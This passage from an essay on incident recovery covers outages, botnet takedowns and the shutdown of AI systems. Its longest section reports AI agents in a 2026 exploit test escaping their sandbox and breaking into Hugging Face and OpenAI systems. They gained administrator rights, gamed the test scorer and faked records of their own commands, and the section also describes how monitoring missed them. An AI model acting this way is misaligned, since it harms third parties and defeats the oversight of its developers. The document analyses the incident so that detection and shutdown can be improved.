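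Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or 20 hours each for 500 technicians, so the repairs alone do not easily explain five days of disruption. Bastian also said that one of Delta's crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Pilots and cabin crew had ended up in the wrong cities while the computers were down, and the airline could not put a crew on a plane until it knew where everyone was. The backlog grew during the repairs and then took further days to clear.

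The companies disagree about whose fault this was. Microsoft and CrowdStrike said Delta had turned down their offers of help, and Microsoft's lawyers argued that the crew system probably did not run on Windows. Delta was preparing to sue, so all three had reason to blame someone else. Even if Microsoft was right about the crew system, the comparison with United suggests a company's recovery depends heavily on its most fragile system, which may not be one that crashed.

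### Facebook locked out

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when someone issued a command meant to measure the capacity of the company's backbone, the worldwide network that connects its data centres. The command instead shut down every connection in the backbone. Software that should have blocked the command let it through because of a bug.

Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. If these sites can't reach the data centres, they treat this as a sign of a faulty connection and automatically stop announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet. With the whole backbone down, they all did so at once, and nobody, including Facebook's staff, could look up Facebook's address. Facebook (2021) wrote that the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools its engineers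 normally use to investigate outages.

Large companies usually keep a second, "out-of-band" network so that administrators can reach equipment when the main one fails. Facebook said that its out-of-band network was also down, but did not say why. Metz (2021), an outsider, guessed in *FB Outage AAR I*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, that staff did not have the addresses of the backup equipment and expected DNS to supply them. That would fit the facts. If he was right, the backup network may have been running, and a printed list of addresses would have let the engineers in.

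Facebook instead sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are designed to be hard to modify even with physical access, so it took extra time to activate the procedures that let the engineers work. After restoring the backbone, they brought services back gradually because individual data centres had been drawing tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credited the smooth restart to its regular drills, in which it deliberately takes a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

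Facebook's outage lasted nearly seven hours, from about 11:40 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to Michigan Public (2021). Facebook has not said how much of that time was spent on travel, getting through the doors or the repair itself. Recovery was much faster than in the CrowdStrike outage because Facebook's millions of servers were not broken. Once engineers restored the connections between the data centres, everything else came back.

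A New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, said that some Facebook employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working, and that security engineers could not get to server areas. It also cited an internal memo about a small team that went to the data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a "manual reset". SFist (2021) noted that people claiming to be Facebook employees had posted on message boards that their badges worked. It also quoted a tweet about the badges by Sheera Frenkel, who co-wrote the Times report, so the two accounts are not independent. Facebook's own explanation does not mention badges. Badges could have failed in some buildings and worked in others, and a badge failing at an office door does not show that the data centres were locked.

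Facebook concluded that better everyday security justified slower recovery from a rare accident. That is reasonable for a company that has to worry about burglars and dishonest employees. But a remote attacker has nobody on site, so in a remote attack the locks on the building and the routers only delay the defenders. A company can keep the locks and still shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may open them in an emergency.

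### Check-in desks after a real attack

In September 2025 airports had to make similar repairs after an attack. Collins Aerospace makes MUSE, software that lets several airlines share the same check-in desks and boarding gates. On 19 September its parent company, RTX Corporation (2025), became aware of ransomware on systems that support MUSE. RTX told investors that these systems are on its customers' networks, not its own. The machines were therefore spread over many airports that Collins did not run.

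The attack disrupted Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin airports, among others. According to BBC's *EU cyber agency says airport software held to ransom by criminals*, an internal memo to Heathrow staff said that more than a thousand computers might be "corrupted" and that people had to do most of the repairs in person. The memo also said that Collins had rebuilt and relaunched its systems, then found the hackers still inside. Collins declined to comment on the memo. The claim about in-person repairs rests on this one leaked document, since DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025) repeats it but cites the BBC.

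At 15 minutes each, a thousand computers would take 250 hours, or ten hours for a team of 25, but the recovery took far longer. According to Berlin Brandenburg Airport (2025), Collins announced on Sunday 21 September that it would soon provide a fully working system again. Eleven days later, the airport's *Update on cyber attack on BER service provider* (2025) gave 5 October as the target for restoring the central system. The airport's IT department would then run extensive security tests, and airlines would be reconnected in stages from 6 October, 17 days after the attack. In the formula, nearly all of this time was D, because the technicians could not usefully repair a check-in desk until Collins had clean software to put on it and the airport was sure that the attackers had gone. If the memo was right about the first rebuild, some of the work had to be done twice.

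Collins also told airline staff not to turn off their computers or log out of MUSE. It did not publicly explain why, but a likely reason is that staff who were already logged in could keep working, while anyone who logged out might not get back in. If so, following the usual instinct to switch everything off would have closed more desks.

The airports could partly manage without MUSE. Berlin cut its connections to the affected systems, according to Michigan Public's *Cyberattack disrupts check-in systems at major European airports* (2025). Passengers of 19 airlines could still use self-service machines there because the airport had deliberately put these on separate infrastructure. British Airways switched to a backup system at Heathrow within a day. Brussels, which could offer only manual check-in and boarding, asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures scheduled for Monday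 22 September. RTX told investors it did not expect the incident to have a material effect on its finances. As with Change Healthcare, others bore much of the cost, but RTX's notice did not mention lending them money.

### Shortening the repair

Some of this delay can be avoided if staff on site do the repairs. In a hypothetical chain of 200 shops with ten computers each, a fault like CrowdStrike's stops all 2,000 computers. Ten technicians from head office, taking 15 minutes per machine and an hour to travel to each shop, would need 700 hours in total, or 70 hours each, which is almost nine working days. If one staff member in each shop did the repairs instead, taking twice as long per machine, every shop would be finished in five hours.

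For that to work, each shop needs printed instructions and the recovery keys for its own machines. If the keys are at head office, the technicians have to read them out over the telephone. At five minutes per machine, the calls would take 167 hours in total, or about two working days for the ten technicians. If the keys are on a server that has crashed, the shops have to wait for someone to repair it.

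Paper keys are a security risk because a burglar who steals both the computer and the sheet can read the disk. However, a remote attacker can't read the sheet, and a locked safe protects it from most burglars. The safe can also hold the numerical addresses of the backup network and the phone numbers of the people who may authorise a repair. A company can test whether this information is complete by switching off its main network for an hour on a Sunday and asking staff to get in without it.

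Remote repair tools would save even more visits, but they are harder to rely on after an attack. A technician can delete a bad file remotely through a server's management controller, which is the quickest method after an accident. After a break-in, however, the attacker may be using the same controller, so the company has to send a person until somebody has checked it. A firm that plans its staffing around remote repair should therefore calculate w, the number of technicians it needs, assuming it can't trust those tools.

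## Emotet: seizing the attacker's own servers

In the cases so far, defenders acted on machines that the attacker had broken into or might break into next. Criminals also need machines to send orders from, usually rented or hacked ones, and the police can seize those. One of the best-measured examples is the seizure of the servers behind Emotet, which European police once called the world's most dangerous malware. Police took over the servers in January 2021, and Emotet's operators needed almost ten months to return.

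### Three main servers

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely through command servers. It began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other gangs access to infected computers. Buyers included the people behind the TrickBot botnet and the Ryuk ransomware. Victims typically opened a Word attachment that looked like an invoice or a COVID-19 notice and enabled its macros, small programs inside the document that then installed the malware.

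The police put Emotet's damage in Germany at 14.5 million euros or more, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). A school district in North Carolina was without its network for about two weeks and lost more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint statement with Europol, describes several hundred Emotet servers around the world. Some managed the infected computers, some infected new ones, and others served the gangs that bought access. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's blog, cites a figure of about 700 from Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). The servers that distributed the malware were mostly hacked websites whose owners seem not to have known. The FBI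 notified authorities in more than 50 countries that hosting companies there had IP addresses the operators had compromised.

According to Eurojust, only eight countries took part in the operation, so it could not have reached every server. But the network had three main servers behind the rest, and two of them were in the Netherlands by the end of 2020.

### Waiting for the servers to move

Dutch police opened their investigation in July 2019 and had a good map of the network by April 2020. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine that interviewed two members of the police's high-tech crime team, reports that the police worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who track Emotet. The map showed three botnets, each with its own victims, servers and encryption keys. An infected computer in one botnet could not connect to another's servers, so seizing one botnet's servers would have left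 the other two running.

Finding the servers had taken nine months, but the police still couldn't reach the three main ones, which were in Russia. Computable reports that requests to Russia for legal help get no results. In September 2020, the operators moved two of the three to a Dutch hosting company. Marijn Schuurbiers, who led the police team, thought the operators had outgrown their old location because the servers handled so much traffic.

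Dutch law lets the police hack into suspects' computers only if the machines are in the Netherlands, as these Emotet servers were. The police began tapping the servers' traffic in October and broke in over the network in December, at night, when the operators were less active. They did not have to remove any machines from the building.

The police could see companies being infected in real time, and ransomware usually followed after a delay. They would have learned more about the gang by staying silent, but they warned the companies as soon as they could, through covert channels that kept the investigation secret.

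Seizing the two Dutch servers alone would probably have failed. The police found backup files on some of the servers they examined, and the gang could have used these to resume operations fairly quickly, according to the Dutch announcement that Privacy-Web carries in English. The police therefore also wanted to end the gang's control of the infected computers.

### The police update

Each infected computer regularly checked the servers for a new version of the malware and installed whatever it found. The Dutch and German police built their own command servers, locked the operators out of the old ones and replaced the next update with a police file. A computer that fetched this file began connecting to the police servers instead, and the operators could no longer reach it. The action took place on 26 January 2021. In Germany, prosecutors seized 17 servers that had controlled infected machines,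 according to Krebs on Security (2021).

The operation produced few suspects. Ukrainian police raided a home and said they had identified two Ukrainian citizens, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Some later accounts say police arrested both, but Computable's reconstruction, published after the takedown, says there had been no arrests.

The police file contained an uninstaller set to run in April 2021, which deleted Emotet's service and the entry that started it with Windows. Until then, the German police collected evidence from more than 50,000 systems that now reported to them, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Jerome Segura of the security firm Malwarebytes told Duo that the police would know how many computers had fetched the file, but not how many had run the uninstaller.

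His firm also called it a thorny matter for the police to send code through a botnet to other people's computers. The US authorities said that the operation touched only what the gang had installed, not the owners' information. Because of that limit, the file left in place any other malware that had arrived through Emotet, so a ransomware gang could still be in a company's network after Emotet was removed in April.

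The gang had also stolen passwords, which seizing the servers did not invalidate. Emotet sent many of its emails from hacked accounts, as replies in real conversations, so each stolen account gave the gang a way to use some email provider's machines. One of the police forces gave Spamhaus, an organisation that fights spam, a list of about 1.3 million such accounts, spread over more than 22,000 domains and roughly 3,000 networks. Spamhaus had to ask those responsible for the domains and networks to get the passwords changed.

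### How strong the comeback was

Emotet stayed offline for 292 days, but other gangs took over much of its trade, so the seizure hurt Emotet's operators more than it helped victims. *February 2021’s Most Wanted Malware* (2021), by the security company Check Point, reports that TrickBot rose from third place to first in the company's malware ranking the month after the seizure.

Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot began installing it, as Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point observed. Emotet's operators apparently could not regain access to their old victims' computers and needed those infected by another gang. TrickBot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who credit the Conti ransomware group with much of the influence behind Emotet's return.

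Researchers disagreed about how strong the new Emotet was, largely because they counted different things. The 2019 figures and most of the 2022 figures come from *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs. The weekly counts are Check Point's, as reported in CyberScoop's *Emotet’s comeback is getting a boost from fellow botnet TrickBot*.

| Measure | Before the seizure | After the return | Share of earlier level |
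|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations newly targeted per week | 219 | 113, three weeks after the return | 52% |
| Infected computers in total | 1.6 million in nine and a half months | 130,000 in under four months | 8% |
| Infected computers seen per day | 40,000 in 2019 | 6,435 in early March 2022 | 16% |
| Command servers | over 300 in one month of 2019 | about 200 in nearly four months | under 67% |

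The first row counts attempts against Check Point's customers, so it measures how busy the gang was rather than how many computers it controlled. The second row compares periods of different length, and per month the new Emotet infected about a fifth as many computers as the old one. The daily figure may be a little low, because the gang's numbers had dropped sharply a few days earlier and were rising again.

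As Emotet recovered, the gang had a steady set of command servers from November, but the number of infected computers did not rise noticeably until mid-January. Servers are easy to replace, but infecting a new computer requires someone to open an attachment. Black Lotus Labs also saw no sign that the gang was using infected computers to relay commands, although such relays had made up as much as 80% of the command servers the lab counted earlier.

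If Emotet would otherwise have continued at its earlier level, and it ran at between a fifth and half of that level after its return, then it lost between 86% and 95% of the activity it would have had from the seizure to early March 2022. Roughly four-fifths of that loss came from the months it was offline.

ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that the NCA found the group had moved $10.5 million through one cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent about $500,000. If all of the $10.5 million was income, nine and a half months offline cost the group about $4.2 million. If all of the spending was on servers, they cost about $21,000 a month. The seizure hurt the group by cutting off its victims and taking away the time it needed to find new ones.

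The gang also learned from the seizure. The new version of Emotet used different encryption and collected details of each infected computer to tell real victims from researchers' test machines. This would have made it harder to map the network again.

Emotet's next big setback came from Microsoft rather than the police. In July 2022 the company began blocking macros in documents from the internet, and infections fell sharply, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023). The operators tried other kinds of attachment, with shrinking results, and went quiet in April 2023. ESET thought they had most likely failed to find an equally good way in, though it could not rule out a change of owner. Changing a default setting on millions of victims' computers may have achieved more than seizing hundreds of servers, but it helped only against gangs that relied on macros.

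### LockBit was back within days

LockBit was a ransomware group that rented its tools to affiliates, criminals who carried out the attacks and shared the ransom. On 20 February 2024 police announced that they had taken down 34 of its servers in eight countries. Two members were arrested in Poland and Ukraine, according to Eurojust (2024). The National Crime Agency took control of the system that affiliates used to build attacks and of the website on which LockBit published stolen data. It also obtained the group's source code and information on 194 affiliates.

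LockBit had a new website within days, so the operation against it kept it offline for far less time than the Emotet operation did. But by May the average number of LockBit attacks a month in Britain had fallen by 73%, according to the National Crime Agency, and the remaining affiliates seemed less skilled. Over those two and a half months, the drop was equivalent to nearly two months without LockBit attacks in Britain.

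The 73% needs some caution because the agency was measuring the success of its own operation. It is also a British figure, though other countries reported falls too. Counting victims on LockBit's website would have made the group look stronger, because LockBit relisted old victims and claimed attacks made with other groups' ransomware.

LockBit could not regain its affiliates' trust by setting up new servers. The police knew that 148 of the 194 affiliates had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Any of them had good reason to work for someone else or to stop. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named and sanctioned LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. The UK government's *UK and allies sanction prolific cyber hacker* describes him as based in Russia. Four arrests and more sanctions followed that October, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*.

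The two cases suggest that seizing servers is most useful when the police also gain something else, such as the affiliates' names or control of the infected computers, because a gang can rent another server in an afternoon.

### When the host is on the attacker's side

An ordinary hosting company will usually hand over a server when a court orders it to. CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach in western Germany, promised to host almost anything, and its customers included online drug markets. The servers stood underground on a fenced site, and the owners could have wiped them if they had known the police were coming.

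German police investigated for nearly five years before they raided the site in September 2019 with more than 600 officers. They arrested several of its operators at a nearby restaurant, away from the controls, and seized hundreds of servers. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of taking part in a criminal organisation, but did not find them guilty of aiding their customers' crimes. Fortifications and an uncooperative host did not protect the servers from a determined state with jurisdiction over the site, but they gave the customers years before the seizure.

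Police have since carried out such raids with less effort. In November 2025 Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers in data centres in The Hague and Zoetermeer from a hosting company that served criminals. Each machine ran many virtual servers rented by customers, so the seizure took thousands of them offline at once. The hardware was in commercial buildings that the host did not control, and police did not have to besiege them.

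In June 2026, the Dutch national cyber security centre announced another Dutch operation, in which it and the police had acted against 200 servers controlling at least 17 million infected devices (NCSC, 2026). Cleaning each device by hand, at 15 minutes apiece, would take 4.25 million hours, about twice the estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. A remote attacker normally gains from having many victims and few machines of its own, but this ratio also makes those machines an attractive target for a defender who can reach them.

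### Limits

The police can use this advantage only where they have jurisdiction. Emotet's main servers were out of reach while they stayed in Russia, and the operators could have left them there. Police tracing a rogue AI across rented machines in several countries would face the same limit.

Schuurbiers accepted that criminals would move their servers elsewhere, but said crime research shows that displacement often reduces crime too. The evidence from Emotet is mixed. After its return, the Netherlands was not among the ten countries with the most command servers, but Germany was second, even though German prosecutors had seized 17 servers there. These rankings count servers in the outer layer, so they are weak evidence of where the operators put the main ones.

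Replacement servers are cheap, so the police have to keep seizing them. Operation Endgame, a series of international actions against malware that gives other criminals access to victims' computers, began in May 2024 by taking more than 100 servers offline, over 30 of them in Dutch data centres, as Computable reported. One target was a malware family called Bumblebee. A year later the police targeted Bumblebee again, along with TrickBot, in a round that took down some 300 servers (Riehle, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, 2025). Operation Endgame's website gives 1,025 servers for the round of November 2025, and another round followed in June 2026 (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). The growing numbers might mean that the police are getting better at seizing servers or that there are more to seize, but they do not show that there is less crime.

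The people who run these networks are mostly still free. In 2024 eight Russians joined Europe's most wanted list over botnets including TrickBot. According to Dark Reading, police were still trying to identify Emotet's developer, whom they knew only as "Odd", more than three years after they had taken his servers.

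## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: AI agents on their developer's own servers

The police who seized Emotet's servers had to wait until the gang moved them to a country where the police could act. In July 2026 an attack came from computers run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which could have stopped it at any time and would have wanted to. OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could break into software. Some of them left the isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, using software flaws and login credentials left exposed on the internet. No person directed them. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. Bills on shutting down AI have since cited the case.

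### Three weekend alerts

The models ran as agents that could use tools, run commands and work for days without a person approving each step. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems, and switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. The agents could still reach one shared internal service, which supplied them with software packages.

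The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the machines' operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | held administrator rights on the package service | OpenAI received an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its tests |
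| 11–13 July | worked inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | took control of a group of OpenAI's servers | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked the two incidents and blocked the test |
| 23 July | | OpenAI's staff reported the whole model family shut down |
| 29 July | | OpenAI found and stopped one more version |

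All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends. On Saturday 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic inside the research environment. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were leaving each other messages on the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped, but OpenAI does not explain why.

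The rule for disconnecting, p × L > c × d, would have favoured stopping. The test had no customers, so each day offline would only have delayed a measurement, and even a small chance of serious harm outweighs such a delay. The staff probably misjudged the danger rather than the effect of a delay.

The second alert came on Sunday 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the service the night before. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC the next morning. The on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or see why it mattered that agents were communicating.

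Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the repair, an agent again reached an outside website. The rebuild had removed the accounts and messages that the agents had left, but OpenAI connected the same main model to the rebuilt server. It had trained that model during weeks when agents could use such a board and reach the internet. The company thinks this training probably made agents more likely to use the service that way again.

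OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Around 26 May, a month before the first alert, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

### What Hugging Face could reach

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrator rights in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The last action that investigators recovered came about 46 hours after the first commands, at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

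Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, and several weak signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

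Hugging Face could not physically unplug the servers it was defending, because they stood in the data centres of companies that rent out computers. According to OpenAI's report, the affected servers were in four regions of the public cloud. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the credentials the agents had used and began replacing others as a precaution. Rob Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem, says in an article for SANS that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from their test around the systems, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in a system, so it was safer to replace whole machines than to check them file by file.

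The agents had also taken over a program run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face had to ask Modal to shut them out. The agents themselves were running at OpenAI, but Hugging Face did not know to ask OpenAI to stop them. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it still did not know which model had driven the attack.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack records to leading commercial AI models, but the providers blocked the requests because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They estimated that the analysis then took hours instead of days. A company that relies on someone else's service to investigate an attack can lose that service partway through, much as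 Facebook's engineers lost their diagnostic tools when the network went down.

The accounts differ on how much the agents took. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. According to this report, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. The industry post-mortem counted three partial datasets (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026), perhaps because it counted only what the agents copied out. OpenAI also lists four private code repositories, which Hugging Face could not take back, and a range of Hugging Face's own credentials, which it could revoke.

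None of these accounts gives the cost of the rebuild or the investigation, which Hugging Face initially bore. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the government had not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law. Who is liable when an AI agent breaks in on its own is unresolved, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

### The agents that stopped on 12 July

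METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

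Some agents coordinated the work and assigned tasks, while others each specialised in one part of the attack. When an agent found a way in or a working credential, it posted this on the board, where hundreds of others could use it.

These figures are estimates. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the transcripts. It caught several errors in that analysis and expects there are others. But METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of that sample, so the figures are unlikely to be far off.

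At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for the stoppage.

Whatever the cause, this was close to an experiment in switching off the leaders of an AI attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, though partly because the agents had found little there that helped them. The attack continued for another 36 hours. On Sunday evening agents joined Hugging Face's private network, and by 00:50 UTC on Monday they were downloading its source code. The remaining agents no longer needed the coordinators, which had left credentials and instructions on the shared board.

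Hugging Face's lockout on Monday ended the agents' access. METR quotes a few that were still running. One thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that a credential no longer worked.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's third alert concerned its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

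In the five and a half hours between, agents went from one service to control of the cluster it ran on. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying servers, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning.

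Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. They found material for forging administrator credentials that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage. Hugging Face had ended the first intrusion six days earlier, but OpenAI had not cleaned up its own systems because nobody there knew that the intrusion had come from OpenAI.

In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, stopped six groups of programs they had started, and disabled 311 package stores they had used for messages. The company then wiped or rebuilt the affected servers and removed the package service from the research environment.

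Both companies describe a remedy that was almost entirely software, and neither mentions anyone unplugging a machine. The Cloud Security Alliance credits the recovery to replacing credentials in bulk, rebuilding machines from fixed copies and using AI to reconstruct events.

Stopping the agents through software worked at OpenAI partly because they did not resist. On 19 July they had the highest administrator rights in the cluster that OpenAI was trying to clean, so they might have been able to undo its changes. OpenAI reports no attempt by the agents to lock out its responders. If the agents had locked them out, OpenAI would have had to cut off the machines another way, probably through its cloud provider. The cluster ran on a managed cloud service, so OpenAI did not own all the cluster's hardware. OpenAI does not say in its report whose data centres the models themselves ran in.

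### Finding every copy

OpenAI had the authority to stop every agent, but it did not know it needed to until days after Hugging Face had published the news of an AI-driven attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The companies discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was the source. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and neither could have identified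 the attacking machines as quickly alone.

That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. Stopping the models took longer because staff were using the same family of models for other work. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the family were shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, that was still handling a small amount of traffic.

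The search therefore took ten days from the third alert. OpenAI had trained these models, kept them on its own systems and given only a few staff access to the main one. The last checkpoint was probably easy to overlook because few people used it. It was not hidden, and OpenAI does not accuse it of any misconduct. Large companies lose track of ordinary servers in the same way, but here one forgotten copy would have been enough to keep the model running.

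Doing without the models caused OpenAI relatively little disruption. The company says that the incident and response did not interrupt its products. The main model was not meant for release, so no customers depended on it. OpenAI gave up some research and had to review each type of work before allowing it to restart. It would have been much harder to stop a model with millions of paying users on 27 June because of one odd alert.

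OpenAI easily passed two of the four tests, since it could reach the agents and could accept the consequences of stopping them. But it failed to find them in time. Hugging Face found the intrusion within two days but could reach only the part on its own systems.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers to the test. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI has never seen a model solve, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

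According to METR, the agents could have submitted the answers they had and earned full marks without such elaborate cheating. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers directly, but they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check.

The accounts contain no sign that agents were trying to survive or to keep running after the test. METR even found that some agents risked ruining their own runs so that others could learn from the result, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to. Neither company reports that agents copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with suitable hardware run it. Every agent therefore depended on OpenAI's systems throughout. Stopping all the runs on any day before 13 July would have left only the programs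 the agents had planted elsewhere, with no agents to direct them.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the record of some of their own commands. The trials were small, and METR found that the agents' stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes.

One of METR's investigators calls the case "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, although the agents were not trying to escape their makers in order to stay alive. That seems fair, because the detection failure did not depend on the agents' motives. OpenAI took 22 days from the first alert to begin stopping them, even though they were not hiding from its staff. Their heavy traffic set off the second alert, and an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would have reason to generate less.

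### New rules for stopping

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, who can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

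This rule changes what happens when people are unsure. Under it, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to pause the run, because they knew which test was responsible and the activity was real. On 19 July, the half hour after the alert would have ended at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the responders connected the alert with ExploitGym only later. Without knowing which runs to pause, they would have had to pause much more of the company's research.

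When OpenAI published its report, it was still building two of the tools that would help. One would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The other would find and stop work across the whole company by type of task, agent or test, the kind of search that took ten days in July. OpenAI also plans to settle in advance who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Lee says the industry post-mortem similarly recommends that any company using agents name a person responsible for each one and agree beforehand who has the authority to shut it down.

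OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company designed the new system knowing what had happened. In addition, the June alert reached the right people, and they decided to do nothing.

Outsiders have not publicly tested the new procedures. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response, its planned fixes and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. CrowdStrike, hired by OpenAI as an outside adviser, helped confirm the main findings and suggest changes. OpenAI says the fixes have also gone through its own safety governance, which includes an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

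An outside evaluator could test without much difficulty how quickly OpenAI can shut down agents on its own servers. The evaluator would have harmless agents started under different names in several parts of the company's research environment, including one on an old checkpoint that hardly anyone uses. The on-call staff would then be asked, preferably on a Sunday, to find and stop them all.

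## Switching off an AI in known data centres: the proposals of 2026

OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 with software commands, which might not work on an AI that resisted. Physical control should be easiest when the AI runs in a known data centre whose operators want it stopped. Several bills before the US Congress would require AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and some would let the government order them to do so. The bills rely mostly on the companies' own software controls.

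### Cutting the power

A large data centre draws electricity from the grid through its own substation. The grid company can cut the supply there in seconds, often from a distant control room, but the servers keep running on backup batteries for the few minutes it takes diesel generators to start. The generators commonly have enough fuel for a day or two without a delivery.

In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made dozens of data centres switch to their own power supply almost at once. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large power station.

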